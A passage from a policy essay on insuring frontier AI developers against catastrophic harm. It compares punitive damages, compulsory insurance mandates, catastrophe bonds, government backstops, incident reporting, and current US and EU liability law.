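The punitive damages are $100 million ÷ 0.05, or $2 billion. The developer pays them only if the smaller accident happens, so their average cost is $100 million, the full expected harm. The safeguard would halve the punitive damages too, which saves the developer another $50 million on average. The developer would now buy the safeguard even at $40 million.

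A developer could try to avoid punitive damages by fixing only the fault behind the smaller accident. Weil would therefore concentrate those damages on accidents that are best prevented by measures that also reduce the larger risk. A small developer couldn't pay $2 billion, so Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous abilities.

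The proposal depends on an estimate that nobody knows how to make well. If a jury put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the award would be $20 billion. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 100 times those damages. *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) gives Weil some support because it let courts consider the harm that conduct could have caused. California doesn't let insurers pay punitive damages, so its legislature would have to change that before a compulsory policy could cover them. The proposal also does nothing if the first serious accident is the catastrophe.

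### Trout's two mandates

Compulsory liability insurance is common in other fields. Massachusetts required drivers to carry it in 1927, and CSIS notes that every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Trout, who works for AIUC, compares two mandates for AI and expects one to fail but recommends the other.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and companies that deploy AI | The few developers at the frontier |
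| Harms | Many kinds, mostly small | Named catastrophes |
| Limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions for catastrophes | Allowed | Barred |
| Captives that insure only their owner | Allowed | Barred |
| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum | For example, an A rating from AM Best |

Trout expects the broad mandate to change little. Several insurers would compete to sell the policies, and most would wait for claims before trying to understand the risk. They would exclude infrastructure failures and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, where he thinks developers' incentives are worst. Google and Microsoft would insure themselves through their captives. AIUC's limits stop at $50 million, so it would probably gain more customers from this mandate than from the narrow one. Trout's preference for the narrow mandate therefore doesn't look self-serving.

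The narrow mandate requires cover that nobody sells, since Trout warns that supply is likely to fail much above $500 million. A law that demanded $2 billion of cover and did nothing else would amount to a ban. CSIS describes a similar effect in shipping. In 2012, American and European sanctions cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, nearly all major oil ports refused uninsured ships, and Iran's exports plummeted. Trout doesn't want a mandate to have that effect on AI.

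He would have the government encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to create a joint underwriting association if they didn't. A joint underwriting association is a pool that insurers have to join. If 200 insurers took equal shares of a $2 billion policy, each could lose at most $10 million on it. If the pool covered five developers on the same terms, each insurer could lose at most $50 million in a year. The pool makes a large loss bearable, but it doesn't make the risk easier to price. If it charged too little, insurers would probably try to recover their losses by charging other customers more, so that dentists and builders, for example, would subsidise frontier developers.

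Trout expects the pool to charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent accidents. The price difference alone may not persuade the richest developers to choose a mutual, since even the whole premium on a $2 billion policy would be only about $200 million a year at a 10 percent rate. They might care more about who reads their confidential records. In a mutual they would help choose the inspectors, while a pool's inspectors would answer to insurance companies.

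Trout would also make the insurer search systematically for new threats, as the federal terrorism insurance programme does. This requirement seems worth including in any form of the mandate. He finds that insurers have priced rare disasters fairly well once they had thought of them, but have suffered ruinous losses from disasters they had not foreseen.

### A catastrophe bond, from sale to payout

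Developers could also raise money for victims from investors. The AI Frontiers proposal for AI catastrophe bonds suggests that regulators could require developers to hold a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a licence.

Suppose a developer arranges a $100 million bond. Investors pay the $100 million to a separate company set up for the purpose, which keeps it in safe assets as collateral. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee, called a coupon. AI Frontiers guesses that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would want four to six times that on top, for a total coupon of 10 to 14 percent. At 12 percent, the developer pays $12 million a year.

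The contract also needs a trigger. A court judgment is accurate but slow, while a measurement, such as the number of outside computer systems a model has broken into, is fast but may not match the harm. AI Frontiers suggests combining them. For example, if the developer's agents break into more than 1,000 companies after 18 months, exceeding the contract's threshold, the $100 million goes into escrow until a court rules.

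| Court's decision | Paid from the bond | Returned to investors | Developer still owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer not liable | Nothing | $100 million | Nothing |
| $60 million in damages | $60 million | $40 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion in damages | $100 million | Nothing | $900 million |

Victims can be sure that the $100 million exists, even if the developer has gone bankrupt. But the money is expensive, since the developer pays six times what investors expect to lose.

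An independent body would score each developer's safety practices, and a better score would lower the coupon. Lowering the coupon from 14 to 10 percent would save the developer in the example $4 million a year. The body would need the same evidence that underwriters struggle to get. AI Frontiers estimates that five developers paying about $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of collateral at first, and that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. The bonds might therefore eventually provide as much coverage as Trout wants the law to require.

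An AI disaster would probably also hit technology shares, so investors may demand a higher coupon for a bond that would lose money just when much of their other wealth was falling. AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, regulators would learn that the risk was higher than they had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they didn't understand the bonds, and regulators couldn't tell which reason applied from the lack of sales alone.

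### Should the government cover the rest?

Some industry officials want the federal government to pay for losses that private insurers can't, according to Hindustan Times. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare such a backstop and introduce it in stages, modelled on the nuclear industry's Price-Anderson Act. A more recent precedent is terrorism insurance, which the government subsidised after the September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion.

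A subsidy is convenient for everyone in the industry but bad for safety. Suppose private insurance pays the first $2 billion of losses from a disaster and the government pays the next $48 billion. A careless developer has a 0.2 percent chance each year of a disaster that uses up all $50 billion of coverage, and a careful one has a 0.1 percent chance.

| Government's yearly fee | Careless developer | Careful developer | Saved by becoming careful |
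|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Same for everyone | $72 million | $72 million | $0 |
| Based on risk | $96 million | $48 million | $48 million |

Without the government backstop, a developer rich enough to pay the $48 billion itself would have saved the same $48 million by being careful. A backstop removes that incentive if it is free or charges a flat fee. Trout similarly criticizes compensation funds such as the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which relies mainly on a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, so careful companies pay the same rate as careless ones.

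Trout compares a well-designed backstop to a tax equal to the expected harm. Weil and Arnold consider an AI risk tax impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. Weil's punitive damages require a similar estimate, but a court would make it after an accident had provided some evidence about the model. Trout suggests that prediction markets might help the government set its fees, but concedes that they need considerable work. Until there is a credible way to set those fees, the staged approach is safer than promising a backstop now.

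### Reporting accidents instead

Schwarcz and Wolff would put less weight on liability and more on making companies report accidents and risks. They expect greater liability to lead insurers to supply lawyers and "symbolic safeguards" that reduce lawsuits without reducing harm. Reports would at least show how often accidents happen and which precautions failed. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that regulators, like insurers, don't yet know which safeguards to require, and that liability can help with some risks.

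SB 53, California's reporting law, limits the penalty for a major incident to $1 million, even if the incident kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Victims can still sue for damages, so a developer that expected an honest report to help them win $2 billion might risk the $1 million penalty rather than report honestly.

CSIS wants a federal incident database modelled on one in aviation, where pilots can report mistakes confidentially and get some protection from penalties. The White House's AI task force similarly recommended in November that federal agencies ease liability to encourage disclosure, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). Removing liability for the harm itself would give developers less reason to prevent it, whereas a rule that only kept the report out of court would still let victims sue.

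Weil and Arnold think transparency alone isn't enough. They point out that scientists have understood climate change well for decades, yet fossil fuel companies still sell fuel because they don't pay for the damage. They seem right about incentives, but Schwarcz and Wolff are right that reporting should come first, because accident reports are one of the few ways insurers can learn which safeguards to reward. Lawmakers could require reports now without giving up liability.

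### Would compulsory cover backfire?

Insurers that had to pay for AI catastrophes would have a reason to lobby for weaker liability laws. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people balance insurers' lawyers within bar associations, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of American limits on lawsuits from the 1970s and 1980s found little sign of the insurance lobby's influence. The study is his best evidence, but the point about awards weakens his case because larger awards would give insurers more reason to lobby. Still, developers already seek protection from lawsuits, as OpenAI did in Illinois, so insurers would be joining an existing campaign.

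CSIS acknowledges the concern that insurers' rules could displace public ones. Insurers don't answer to voters and don't have to consider the public interest beyond their own losses. But CSIS argues that legislation is often too slow. Congress debated cybersecurity from the mid-1990s into the 2020s and passed only narrow laws, while insurers decided what companies did in practice. This shows that insurers can act faster than Congress, but there is little evidence that their cyber requirements worked.

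Private rules can also lead to public ones. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments routinely adopt its model codes as law. Trout adds that insurers lobbied for laws requiring airbags. A legislature could reduce the danger of displacement by setting a date to review the insurer's standard and decide which parts to make law.

Developers might also treat the cover as a licence to take risks. Even with a $2 billion policy, a rich developer would bear $18 billion of a $20 billion disaster. The danger is greater if lawmakers give insured developers something in return, such as a cap on their liability. Trout acknowledges that a cap would lower premiums but might make developers more careless, and thinks this effect would be small if the cap were high enough. Weil and Arnold warn against broad protection for companies that merely publish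 information and accept outside checks, because it would remove those companies' reason to take precautions that nobody had thought to require.

Small firms would struggle to pay. Trout's mandate applies only to the leading developers, but the law would have to define which developers those are. A House draft bill discussed below sets the threshold at $500 million in yearly revenue. A company just above that threshold would spend 40 percent of its revenue on a $2 billion policy at a 10 percent rate, while one just below it would spend nothing. Trout suggests that the required cover could grow with a developer's activity, which would avoid this jump in cost. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, since a start-up can train a powerful model before it sells anything.

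The hardest objection to answer is that some harms are too large for any insurer to cover. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs trillions. An insurer with a $2 billion limit expects to lose $200,000 a year from it. That would pay for only half the computing credits METR used in its six days at OpenAI, so the insurer has far more reason to look for more likely accidents. Doing so may still reduce the risk of catastrophe if the two share causes, such as a badly sealed test environment. Trout also accepts that insurance works poorly for harms that are spread thinly over many people or whose cause nobody can trace, because liability law works poorly for them too.

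### What does the law require now?

No federal or state law in the United States appears to require frontier developers to insure against harm from their models, and there seems to be no pending bill that would. The nearest equivalent is California's vehicle code, which requires companies that test self-driving cars to have $5 million of insurance, a surety bond or proof that they can insure themselves. Trout's narrow mandate would not let developers insure themselves.

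Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists measures on safety, transparency and outside verification for AI developers that New York, Illinois and Virginia had enacted by 3 August 2026. The list doesn't include SB 3444, the Illinois liability shield. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California's government published recommendations on 18 November for new safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

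Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports, but several proposals would affect developers' liability and so what they might insure. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers over defective AI systems, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. A company that deployed the system could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent, so business customers would have a reason to ask whether their developer was insured. The Act would also apply to harm that happened before it passed, so insurers could face claims they hadn't priced.

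Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would go further. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, and that courts wouldn't enforce contracts that unreasonably limited liability. That rule might override terms like OpenAI's, which cap what a customer can recover at a year's fees. The draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years.

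Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own plan for catastrophic AI risks on the same day in October. Grande (2026) covers both proposals in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

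Federal law might prevent states from requiring insurance. Trahan and Jay Obernolte released the House draft with the $500 million threshold, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June. For three years, it would block state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, while leaving general laws in place, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). That could block an insurance mandate aimed at developers, though ordinary negligence law would still apply. Anthropic's draft bill would also override some state laws. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill's requirements to test models, report serious incidents and accept outside reviews, but doesn't mention insurance.

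The European Union has changed its liability rules without making insurance compulsory. Its revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a developer can owe damages for a defect without having been negligent. If a developer defies a court order to hand over evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. But a developer can usually avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may be a strong defence for a new kind of model.

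Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for losses that follow from death, injury, psychological harm, or damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work. A person hurt by a model's bad instructions might be able to claim, but the shop that lost $5.5 million to a faulty refund agent could not.

In 2020, the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission left this requirement out of the AI liability directive it proposed in 2022, and dropped that proposal in 2025. The new Product Liability Directive requires the Commission to report by December 2030 on several matters, including whether companies can get product liability insurance.
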